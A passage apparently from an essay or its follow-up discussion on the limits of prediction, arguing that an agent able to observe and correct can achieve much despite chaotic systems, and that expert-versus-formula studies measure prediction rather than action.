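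Steering events also has limits, though one reader's claim in the discussion of the essay, that no agent can control more than it can predict, is too strong. An agent that can keep observing and correcting, as Charles's mother did, needs to predict only a short way ahead. But it has to keep doing so, because, as another reader noted, the effect of an intervention in a chaotic system is soon lost once the agent stops intervening. Other people may also be watching and pushing back, and they can cancel out a small intervention with much less intelligence than it took to design. They can even make themselves harder to steer by deciding some things at random.

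A low limit on prediction therefore does not imply a low limit on achievement, and to that extent the argument for headroom still holds. This reply applies most to tasks such as medicine, engineering or running a company, where an agent can run tests, gather data and correct its mistakes. It does not apply to tasks that consist only of forecasting, such as betting on an election that the forecaster cannot influence.

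Comparisons between experts and formulas measure how well people predict from a fixed set of facts, not how well they choose which facts to collect, prepare for surprises or respond when a plan goes wrong. People may be able to improve a great deal at those skills, but showing this would take studies that compare the results of actions, such as how many patients recover or how many children finish school.
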